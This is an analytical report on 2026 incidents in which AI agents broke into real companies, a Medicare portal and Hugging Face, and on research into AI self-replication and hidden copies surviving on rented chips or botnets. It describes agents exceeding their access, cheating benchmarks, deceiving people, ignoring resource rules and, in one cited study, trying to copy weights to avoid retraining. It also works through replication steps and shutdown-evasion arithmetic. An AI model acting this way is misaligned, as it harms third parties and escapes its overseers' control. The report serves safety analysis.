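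Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, also during tests by Irregular. According to press reports collected by Willison, Google knew by July but said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google's explanation was that Gemini had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified a company as real. In another case involving Irregular, an OpenAI model attacked a real website that had the same address as a fictional target.

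Four developers reported break-ins during tests run by the same contractor, and several described the same kind of mistake, so these disclosures are not independent. The number of companies involved makes the problem look more widespread than the evidence supports. AISI's case and the attack on Hugging Face had other causes.

The evidence about the Chinese company Moonshot is weaker because it comes from one outside firm. In *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, the US research firm Frontier Security says that Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a sandbox developed by AISI. The OECD's incident database entry, *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), attributes the escape to a configuration flaw. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing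 environment* reports that the model did not attack anyone else's website or service.

### Incidents outside security tests

Some of OpenAI's agents caused problems during ordinary research tasks. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that in June, an agent working on a health research task gained access to public and non-public data on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australian officials disclosed this in September.

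Agents taking a web research benchmark spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages by editing public wikis. Four outside researchers discovered this, and three of them later reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. Willison quotes the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, as saying that it looked for similar activity on its own sites and found unauthorised edits and hundreds of thousands of data queries. In October, The New York Times reported that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a US State Department website, none of which was processed.

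These cases show that agents sometimes attack real systems even when no one has asked them to practise hacking. They also suggest that the companies' disclosures are incomplete, since outsiders found several of the incidents first.

### How close the incidents came to a takeover stage

| Case | What it resembles | Weights copied? | Agents still running unseen afterwards? | Aim beyond the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
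| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Covert distribution, but without the model itself | None reported | None reported after the shutdown, though later agents reused access that earlier ones had left behind | Mainly cheating on the benchmark; some agents gave up their own scores to help others |
| Anthropic | Building influence, through access to systems and an attempt to get money | No | None reported | No sign of one |
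| AISI | Building influence, through deception of people | None reported | None reported; AISI ended every run | No sign of one |
| Meta and Google | Building influence, through access to systems | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Moonshot | Leaving a sandbox, the first step in covert distribution | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Medicare portal | Building influence, through access to data | None reported | None reported | None reported |

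"None reported" is stronger evidence in some rows than in others. OpenAI and AISI published long technical reports, and Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to escape, but Meta and Google said very little. For Kimi K3, copying the weights would hardly matter, because when AISI and CAISI tested the model in July, Moonshot was planning to release them publicly by the 27th, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

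The biggest practical difference was that the model's weights never left OpenAI's control, so the company could still stop the agents by cutting off inference. Replication experiments can test whether current models could set up a working copy elsewhere.

Stopping the agents did not remove everything they had made. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in the research systems. AISI's agents similarly used accounts that one of them had left online. The work could continue without any particular agent surviving, because the next one could pick it up. This is a modest form of persistence, and much easier than copying a model.

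Most of these agents' aims were limited to their tasks. Even the agents that sacrificed their own scores did so to help other agents cheat on the same benchmark. The attack on Hugging Face did not help them cheat. The agent that had assigned much of the earlier work hoped to find a link between Hugging Face's systems and the benchmark, and it seemed to lose interest when others found none. An agent seeking lasting power would have had reason to keep its access even without such a link.

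### Badly run tests or a real warning?

Many people in the industry blame the tests. In *Meta latest to tell world its AI agent wandered out* (Page, 2026), Ilia Kolochenko, head of the security company ImmuniWeb, attributes the reported escapes to poorly isolated test environments. Anthropic similarly considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told Claude that it had no internet access and asked it to break into something, and Claude did so. On this view, the remedy is better isolation, clearer instructions and closer monitoring.

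Kolochenko also suspected that some of the disclosures were "part of a well-orchestrated marketing campaign", and the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether they were a publicity stunt. The later disclosures make this hard to believe. Google kept quiet for about two months, and Australian officials complained that OpenAI was slow to tell them about the Medicare portal. Companies that wanted to advertise their models' hacking skills would hardly have waited for journalists and outside researchers to find the evidence.

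Others see the incidents as a warning about the models themselves. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls the attack on Hugging Face a warning shot and reports that researchers think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls what AISI saw "genie behavior", a term that fits an agent doing what someone asked in a way nobody wanted.

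A faulty test explains how an agent could reach a real company, but not what it did next. In tests with the same contractor, Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, while Gemini and Anthropic's newest model stopped. The cases are few and the tasks differed, so this is not a fair comparison of the models, but a mistake in the test environment cannot be the whole explanation if some models attack and others hold back. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had not mistaken it for part of a simulation, and they knew that they were going beyond their instructions.

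The incidents are therefore good evidence that some current agents will deceive people and break into systems to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it, but they add very little evidence that agents want power for its own sake or are waiting for a chance to seize it. Better isolation would have prevented many of the break-ins, but it would not have changed what the agents were willing to do. Isolation will also become less common as people give agents more access in ordinary work.

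The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, is concerned about that kind of use. In OpenAI's tests, messages from one agent changed what others did, even though each ran in its own sandbox. Green argues that personal agents connected to email and shared documents could similarly pass along harmful instructions, so isolating each agent might not be enough. This is still a prediction, but it describes a kind of covert spread that wouldn't require moving any model weights.

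### Official responses

US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on 7 August. She questioned whether the company's sandboxes and monitoring were adequate and asked how it decided when to test models with reduced safeguards.

Australia's response focused on how long OpenAI took to disclose the Medicare breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company had taken "way too long", according to Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026). Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show delays in Canberra too. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon said new monitoring would let staff intervene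 immediately and stop training if models used the internet in ways they were not supposed to.

The European Commission may go further and open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, it sent both companies requests for more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Under the EU's AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

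The Act may not cover these cases, because it exempts research activities and most of the break-ins happened while companies were testing or training unreleased models. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts had questioned that interpretation in October.

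## Can an AI system copy itself to other machines?

As far as anyone has reported, the agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 did not move their models' weights to other machines. To spread further covertly, a system would have to set up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help, which researchers call autonomous replication. Several models have done this in experiments. How much these results matter depends on what the models copied, how much help the researchers gave them, and whether a model would try to replicate unprompted.

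### The parts of replication

METR published an early definition of this ability and a first set of tests for it in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked whether a system could do four things on its own: make money, use money or other resources to get more computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and change its approach when a strategy fails. They did not require it to steal its own weights from its developer, because someone else might leak or steal them and the researchers wanted to know what the system could do after that.

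Later evaluators divided replication into four slightly different parts, which they can test one at a time.

| Part | What the system needs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | The files of a model, either its own or another | The developer's security, if the model is not public |
| Obtaining a computer | A machine with suitable chips, which it rents or takes over | Identity checks, lack of money, a shortage of suitable machines |
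| Setting up a working copy | The right files and software, and a model that answers requests | Lack of disk space, software faults, slow transfers |
| Keeping it running | Continuing access to the machine | An unpaid bill, a restart, an owner who notices |

A system can score well on each of the four parts and still be unlikely to complete them all. If it succeeds 60% of the time at each part, and any failure ends the attempt, it will complete all four about 13% of the time. If it can try each part twice, the figure rises to about 50%. Its chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt alerts someone who could prevent another try.

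### What counts as a copy

People use "self-replication" for three arrangements that leave the developer in very different positions.

| What the agent puts on the new machine | Where the model then runs | Can the original developer switch the copy off? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own weights and agent program | On the new machine | No |
| An openly available model and an agent program | On the new machine | No, but the copy is a different and often weaker model |
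| Only its agent program | In the developer's data centre | Yes, by cutting off inference |

A closed model such as Claude or GPT can install an open model on another machine without access to its own weights. The new agent might continue the same task if it received the same instructions, but it would not have the original model's abilities or any hidden goals the original had picked up in training.

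A model might also train its own offspring. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) had small language models reproduce by copying and altering their weights, by producing a "genome" that trains a new model, and by teaching a new model from samples of their own text. Selection improved these small models over time. Leading models could write programs that reproduce in this way. But Hintze found that replicating by teaching offspring was still technically and economically infeasible for a large model, so the main concern for now is that models could copy existing files.

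### METR's agents and the "red line"

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents from GPT-4 and an early version of Claude and gave each 12 tasks, ranging from finding a password in a set of files to installing an open model on a rented server. Human overseers checked actions that could affect the outside world. They also overrode the models' refusals, because the aim was to measure ability, not willingness.

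The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, but could not recover when something went wrong. When one agent had to trick a volunteer student into giving up login details, it researched a different person with the same name. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the agents were far from being able to copy themselves in the real world, but warned that these results gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

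A year later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They told each of two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, to create a running copy of itself on the same device, and gave it no help. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine, and neither model ever refused.

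The researchers chose open models so that each copy would be complete, with its own weights. But the weights were already on the machine, which had eight powerful chips and enough memory for two copies, so the agents did not have to find, pay for or break into a computer. The researchers had also seen an agent copy itself between two computers on a local network, but for safety they ran the trials they counted on a single isolated machine.

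The same paper describes an agent that avoided shutdown by replicating. The researchers had added code that detected the shutdown and told the agent to copy itself first. Because the agent was following an instruction, the result shows how a person could make an agent harder to switch off, but not that the agent wanted to survive. In one of the failed trials, an agent trying to fix a fault shut down the program running its own model.

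A follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate, including some with models of only 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer. Together, the two papers showed that ordinary open models could set up a working copy of themselves once they had the weights and a suitable machine.

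### From 5% to 60%

RepliBench, a benchmark that the UK AI Security Institute introduced in 2025, tests all four parts of replication separately. Its 20 evaluations use simplified settings and include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

The benchmark's early results can overstate how reliably a model performs the tasks. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored more than 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. That score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeded on only 7% of attempts would have about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. The score therefore shows that a model can sometimes do a task, but the model could still fail nearly every time when it had only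 one try.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares models on only 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two leading models had passed 60%. This does not mean that a model had a 60% chance of replicating, since it attempted each task separately.

The best models did well at simplified versions of getting money and computing power, and less well at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, agents installed copies successfully but did not have to obtain money or computing power. The results probably differ partly because installing a model on a prepared machine is much easier than installing it on an unfamiliar one. The AI Security Institute thought models at the time were unlikely to succeed in real-world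 conditions.

### Copying to keep a service running

Pan and colleagues told their agents to replicate. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) tested what agents would do without that instruction. Each agent was part of an overloaded online service running on a cluster, a group of computers managed together. Its task was to restore the service to a healthy state. It had a manual for the cluster and permission to use the cluster's controls, and it could add copies of itself to share the load.

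Most models added copies. But a competent engineer would do the same with an overloaded service, so replication alone was not a sign of danger. The more useful measure was whether an agent made more copies than the job required. The table shows some of the results over ten trials per model.

| Model | Trials with at least one new copy | Trials with more copies than needed | Total copies |
|---|---|---|---|
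| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 10% | 38 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 32 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, turned similar results into a risk score:

risk = share of trials with a copy × (½ × share of trials with too many copies + ½ × total copies, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1)

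Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5 72B both made copies in every trial, but Claude scored 0.05 and Qwen scored 1.00. The score separates careful copying from reckless copying, although a single trial can strongly affect it. GPT-4o scored 0.55 even though it made too many copies in only one trial. That trial, which must have produced at least 11 of the model's 38 copies, accounts for much of its score.

Shanghai AI Lab also tested whether agents would obey a rule against using the cluster's resources. Under the rule, o4-mini made a copy in 20% of trials, down from 90% without it. When the researchers also told o4-mini that another agent would replace it if it failed, the share rose to 30%. They took this as a sign that pressure to survive made the model more willing to break rules, but with ten trials in each condition, the rise is one extra trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made no copies under the rule,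 with or without the threat.

Claude Sonnet 4 made copies in every trial despite the rule, though never more than it needed. The instructions did conflict, since the agent could hardly repair the service without using some of the cluster's resources. Even so, Shanghai AI Lab is generous in describing this behaviour as conservative, because the model limited its overuse but still disobeyed the rule.

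A later version of the experiment, reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gave agents a stronger reason to move. The cluster repeatedly removed an agent's copies to free up resources, while the agent had to keep its service available. The lasting solution was to set up a separate service elsewhere in the same cluster. Of 21 models and variants, 18 made at least one new copy in some trial, but only seven completed the move in any trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended reasoning switched off did best, completing the move in 70% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 90 extra copies over its trials but completed the move in only 20% of them.

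Many agents could add copies to the service that the cluster was shrinking, but they kept doing so without working out why it wasn't helping.

These experiments are weaker evidence about escape than their vocabulary suggests, and they show more about how agents use resources people have given them than about whether agents tend to leave. Shanghai AI Lab defines self-replication as copying weights, agent software and everything needed to run them onto other machines, but its agents worked inside one cluster supplied by the researchers. The Claude, GPT and Gemini agents called models hosted by the models' developers, so they copied only their agent programs, and the developers could have stopped every copy at once.

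### Breaking into a machine and installing a copy

In earlier experiments, researchers gave agents access to the machines they copied themselves to. In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told an agent to break into a named server on an isolated network and install a working model and agent program there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

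The open Qwen models copied their own weights. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open Qwen model instead. Air and colleagues leave refusals out of their main success rates, which changes those rates a lot for some models.

| Model | Release | What it installed | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Qwen | 6% | 6% |
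| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Qwen | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Qwen | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Qwen | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | Qwen | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Qwen | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Not given | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Not given | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The rate excluding refusals better measures ability. The rate over all runs is closer to what someone would get by asking, but it depends on how the request is worded, and the refusals were inconsistent. People can also remove an open model's safety training. Air and colleagues therefore put little trust in refusals as a defence.

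Claude's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Each model had only about 36 runs that it did not refuse, but the change is too large to be chance. Almost all of the improvement came after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 of its runs, copied the weights there in eight and got a working copy in two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs, copied the weights in all 35 and got 29 working copies. Because the older model broke in every time, the experiment can't show how much better the newer one was at hacking.

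The Qwen results matter more for full self-replication, because those models moved themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single high-end chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, succeeded as often as the much larger GPT-5.4 when neither refused. Many of the remaining failures happened because transfers took too long or agents ran out of context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at once. Better agent software could probably fix some of these failures without improving the model.

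### Four machines on three continents

A copy becomes much harder to contain if it can make another copy. Air and colleagues first tested this in a simulated network with Qwen3.5-122B. They saved successful copies and used them to start attacks on new servers. The success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, excluding refusals. If each copy had only one attempt, about one starting run in a thousand would produce all three copies. This figure illustrates how quickly the chance of success falls with each further copy. It is not a forecast, because a real system might be able to try again.

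They then ran the chain on four rented machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave one prompt to an agent using Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine. The agent broke into the second machine, installed a full copy of itself and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy to the fourth. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, and nobody intervened. The researchers stopped it there, although the last copy was working and could have gone on.

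This is the clearest demonstration so far of a model spreading from machine to machine with its own weights, but it does not give a success rate for such chains. The researchers had also set up all four machines in advance, with the next target always at the same address, so the agents had to work out how to get in but did not have to search for targets.

### What the test conditions supplied

Suitable hardware may be the most important thing the researchers provided. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two high-end chips, which most servers on the internet do not have. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding a reachable machine with the right chips and security weak enough to break through, but they did not test that step.

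The target servers were also unusually easy to break into. Each had one deliberate weakness and none of the monitoring or extra layers of defence that a company would normally use, and they exposed login details more readily than most real systems do. These conditions limit how far the success rates apply to the real world. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more capable models than those in the experiment, and agents broke into well-defended real systems later in 2026. The shortage of suitable machines is still a reason for comfort, but the ease of the targets is a weaker one than it was in May.

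All of Palisade's agents were following instructions to replicate, so their success is evidence that they can replicate, not that they would try to without being told. The AI Security Institute reported that it had seen no model released up to October 2025 try to replicate spontaneously, even as scores on its tests rose.

Models have tried to copy themselves in scenarios that gave them a strong reason to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and others on Claude 3 Opus. After training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. The researchers had designed the situation to provoke a conflict, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, but they show that a model can try to copy itself without a person suggesting it.

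Even if an open model has no motive of its own to replicate, a malicious person who wanted a self-spreading program could tell it to. Air and colleagues therefore treat deliberate release as a separate danger. It faces fewer obstacles than an escape by a leading closed model, which would have to get its weights past its developer's security and then find much more powerful hardware. Either kind of copy might still fail to last or grow.

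### Why two companies dropped the threshold

Autonomous replication was once prominent in the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first listed it as an ability that would require ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, version 2.0 of the policy, in 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3. Version 3.0, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework moved replication from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model.

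OpenAI's framework tracks only dangers that meet a set of criteria, including being plausible, measurable and severe. Dangers that do not yet meet them all but still need work go in a research category, and there is a reasonable case for putting replication there. Copying files and starting a program does little damage in itself. The harm would come from what the copies did next, such as hacking or speeding up AI research, which companies can track directly. A threshold based only on setting up a copy would also be a poor guide to when a company should hold back a model, since small open models have been able to set up copies since 2024.

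The case against dropping self-replication as a tracked risk goes back to Kinniment and colleagues, who argued that once a system can replicate and adapt on its own, it becomes much harder to estimate the most harm it could do. A safety assessment would have to consider what thousands or millions of copies might achieve over years, including improving themselves, instead of what one agent can do in a test. A company that tracks hacking and AI research separately could judge each risk acceptable and still miss the combined risk from a system that can do both and that nobody can switch off. The timing is also awkward, because both companies relaxed their rules while measured ability was rising quickly.

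In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab proposed a new warning threshold that would call for extra safeguards when a model scored below 0.4 on a safety scale. Several Qwen models already scored below that. But the scale mainly penalises agents for making too many copies inside a cluster. A model that made exactly as many copies as it needed would look safe, even if it were very good at moving to other people's machines. A better threshold would be based on tests of the whole process of spreading, including finding a suitable machine and keeping access to it, which none of these experiments covered in full.

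## Could hidden copies survive and multiply?

A copy on a machine that its developer does not control lasts only until someone finds it, the rent goes unpaid or the hardware fails. To matter in a takeover, copies would have to replace those losses and keep growing in number for months or years. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their test environments, but that full escape remains hypothetical.

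### METR's rogue replication model

In November 2024, METR published a threat model that follows an escaped system through five steps.

1. A model gets loose, for example because someone steals or leaks its weights.
2. It obtains computing power.
3. It uses that computing power to run more copies.
4. The copies avoid the people who try to shut them down.
5. The copies cause harm on a large scale.

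METR thought the authorities would struggle to shut down hidden clusters of machines. The authors disagreed about whether the copies could ever control 10,000 or more of Nvidia's powerful H100 AI chips. In the takeover stories, Clymer's U3 assembles the equivalent of about 10,000 high-end chips outside the laboratory, while Sable gets by on 2,000 for years.

METR gave this threat model lower priority than some other dangers but did not drop it. In a late 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR named two abilities as precursors to a significant risk of AI takeover: speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold, and rogue replication, which is the ability of AI systems to acquire and keep the resources they need to run without humans, and to evade shutdown. METR considered the risk of takeover probably low if AI systems had neither ability, although it allowed for other routes, such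 as sabotage inside AI companies.

METR then judged that rogue replication was very unlikely within six months. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning the model could complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. An aggressive extrapolation gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026, and METR thought even 20 hours would be too short for rogue replication. It expected some tasks to remain too hard, such as setting up a language model to keep running when hardware fails, which is close to what a rogue copy would have to do. METR also noted that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks, and that police and fraud investigators would be working against a rogue copy.

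The argument from time horizons has weakened since then. By spring 2026, METR had found agents completing projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The argument about opponents has weakened less, because the same agents were still poor at stealth and at anticipating what an adversary would do. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the 2025 report.

### How much computing power could stay hidden?

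Renting 10,000 chips at, say, $2 an hour each would cost $20,000 an hour, or about $175 million a year. If each chip and its cooling drew one kilowatt, they would use 10 megawatts in total, about as much as 8,000 American homes. A cluster of that size in one building would need a large grid connection and a staff. Chips scattered among many providers would be less conspicuous, but somebody would still have to pay for them all, and each provider would have a customer it could check.

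The same chips would support a fairly small workforce by the standards of an AI company. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per weight needs at least 13 H100s, and the chips could hold at most 769 copies. If each copy could work on 30 tasks at once, there would be about 23,000 agents. By comparison, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the single test that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

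A hidden copy needs much less to survive than to multiply. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster nobody monitors. If only a limited group had the weights, the authorities might still prevent them from spreading, but they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. The paper also notes that some systems able to replicate might spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale harm.

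Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, described the rented version to the Associated Press. In his example, an AI system finds a way to run on a cloud company's hardware, either paying for the service itself or running at the expense of a customer who doesn't know it is there. "They can't unplug you," he said, according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). This is too strong for an AI that pays for its own service, since a cloud company can close any account, but the company would have difficulty knowing which one to close.

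Such a population could also start with ordinary business agents rather than an escape from a laboratory. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that learn to copy themselves, secure computing power and keep running after their task ends. The organisation that deployed them believes it has shut them down, but they continue as a "shadow population" whose actions people can still trace to that organisation. In this scenario, nobody has the authority to shut them down on every network involved.

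### Botnets and what became of them

A system that could not pay for machines might hijack them to form a botnet, a network of computers or other devices under one controller. The owners often notice nothing, because infected cameras and laptops keep working as usual. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal data and flood websites with traffic until they fail.

Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers in more than 190 countries. Worms are programs that spread between machines without anyone having to install them. Microsoft had already released an update that fixed the flaw Conficker mainly relied on, but many owners had not installed it. A coalition of companies and researchers contained the worm by blocking the internet addresses from which it collected instructions, so the people behind it could do little with the infected machines.

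The Mirai malware, which researchers found in August 2016, infected household devices such as cameras and routers. Restarting a device removed it, but an unprotected device could be reinfected within minutes. Mirai's three creators pleaded guilty in 2017. By then one of them had published the code, and other people were building new versions.

| Botnet | Size | What people did about it | What remained |
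|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Millions of computers | Updated Windows and blocked the worm's source of instructions | About 400,000 infected computers in 2015 |
| Coreflood | More than 2.3 million computers | In 2011 the FBI, with court approval, began deleting it from the computers of owners who consented | 10% of the botnet in the United States and 25% worldwide |
| Ramnit | About 3.2 million computers at its peak | Europol and the security company Symantec dismantled it in 2015 | New infections about nine months later |
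| Mirai | About 600,000 devices at its peak | Prosecutors convicted its creators | New versions by other people |

Botnets can therefore last for years, but defenders have often made them useless long before cleaning every machine. They disabled Conficker by cutting the connection between the infected machines and their controller. This method would still work against a large model directing thousands of simple devices from one place, but not if every device ran its own model and could act without outside instructions. Air and colleagues make this point about their own experiments, writing that there would be "no single off switch" for a population of replicating agents.

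### Why hijacked home computers suit a large model badly

Whether each device could hold its own copy of a model depends mainly on memory. The trillion-parameter model discussed earlier takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If a home computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, and a hidden program could use 8 of them without the owner noticing, one copy of the model would have to be split across 125 computers.

Splitting the model up makes it very slow. A language model writes one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time, and the calculation for each token has to pass through the slices in order. If each transfer between two homes takes 50 milliseconds, an ordinary internet delay, one token takes 125 × 0.05 = 6.25 seconds. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes about an hour and three quarters. A data centre producing 50 tokens a second would finish it in 20 seconds, because its chips sit next to each other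 and exchange data far faster.

Home computers also get switched off or disconnected. If each has a 99% chance of staying on and connected for the next hour, the chance that all 125 do so is about 28%. The chance that they all last long enough to finish the answer is about 11%. Spare machines would help, but they would require a larger botnet and more traffic between homes. The system would also have to manage the kind of fault-tolerant setup that METR listed as too hard for agents in 2025.

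These figures are illustrative, and better engineering could improve on them. The computers could also work on other answers while they waited for one another, so a very large botnet might do a fair amount of work in total. But an agent needs to see the result of one step before it takes the next, and each step would take hours. A large model running this way would have great trouble keeping up with a person trying to find it.

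### Small models on household devices

A model that fits on one machine avoids the delay. Developers can also store weights less precisely, at half a byte each, with some loss of quality. The table uses the same illustrative 8 gigabytes of spare memory per computer.

| Model size | Memory at one byte per weight | Memory at half a byte | Home computers needed at half a byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 63 |
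| 27 billion | 27 GB | 13.5 GB | 2 |
| 9 billion | 9 GB | 4.5 GB | 1 |

The 27-billion-parameter row matches the size of the open Qwen model that copied itself across four rented machines in Palisade's experiment. That model would need two of these ordinary home computers, or one good gaming computer.

Anthropic tested the smaller end of this range. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) report that a 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on eight of nine types of hardware. They concluded that small models may be months away from replicating across cheap internet-connected products such as smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. Ordinary malware works only on devices it was written for, but a model could work out how to run on an unfamiliar one.

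At the time of the study, models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to do the same by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had removed some security steps from the tests. A model that passes them might therefore still fail against a device with its normal protections, though cheap household devices often have few. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Anthropic had not found any replicator that was fully out of control.

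Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to take days to double. Slow hardware alone could account for that. A model of this kind has to read all its weights to produce each token. A TV box that could hold a 4.5-gigabyte model in memory and read 5 gigabytes a second would need 0.9 seconds per token. At that speed, an agent that had to write 200,000 tokens to find a device, get in and install a copy would need about 50 hours. By comparison, the Slammer worm of 2003, which contained no AI, initially doubled about every 8.5 seconds.

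With a doubling time of three days, one copy would still become about a million in 60 days if nobody removed any. But defenders would have those two months to study the copies, whereas the Slammer worm took no more than ten minutes to infect most of the computers it could reach.

A month before the study, Anthropic's chief executive made a far larger claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly, Amodei (2026) warned that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*). Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reported that experts doubted such a botnet was feasible, and some who spoke to the Associated Press found the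 idea far-fetched because the internet is so divided.

The doubters have the stronger case that hidden copies could not take over the whole internet. Conficker infected millions of computers and came nowhere near doing so, and Anthropic's own experiments involve slow copies on weak devices. But a botnet could do serious damage without controlling the whole internet. ABC News recalls the faulty software update that grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world in 2024, because so many organisations relied on the same few providers.

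A fugitive agent might also not need its own model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes agents that copy only the files containing their instructions, memory and character, and send their requests to a commercial model. These files are tiny compared with a model's weights. The model's provider could cut such agents off if it could tell them apart from its paying customers' agents. In a comment, the post's author expects the distinction between these agents and those with their own model to fade as open models improve, because these agents could then run a model themselves.

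### When a population grows

On rented machines, the number of copies grows only if their income pays for new copies faster than people find the old ones. As a formula:

monthly growth = (income − running cost) ÷ cost of a new copy − share found each month

The formula uses each copy's monthly income and running cost, and assumes that every spare dollar goes into new copies. Suppose a copy of a small model costs $1,500 a month to run, roughly the rent of one chip at $2 an hour, and setting up another costs $3,000. A copy that earns $1,800 a month has $300 left over, which pays for a tenth of a new copy. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of what a real system could earn.

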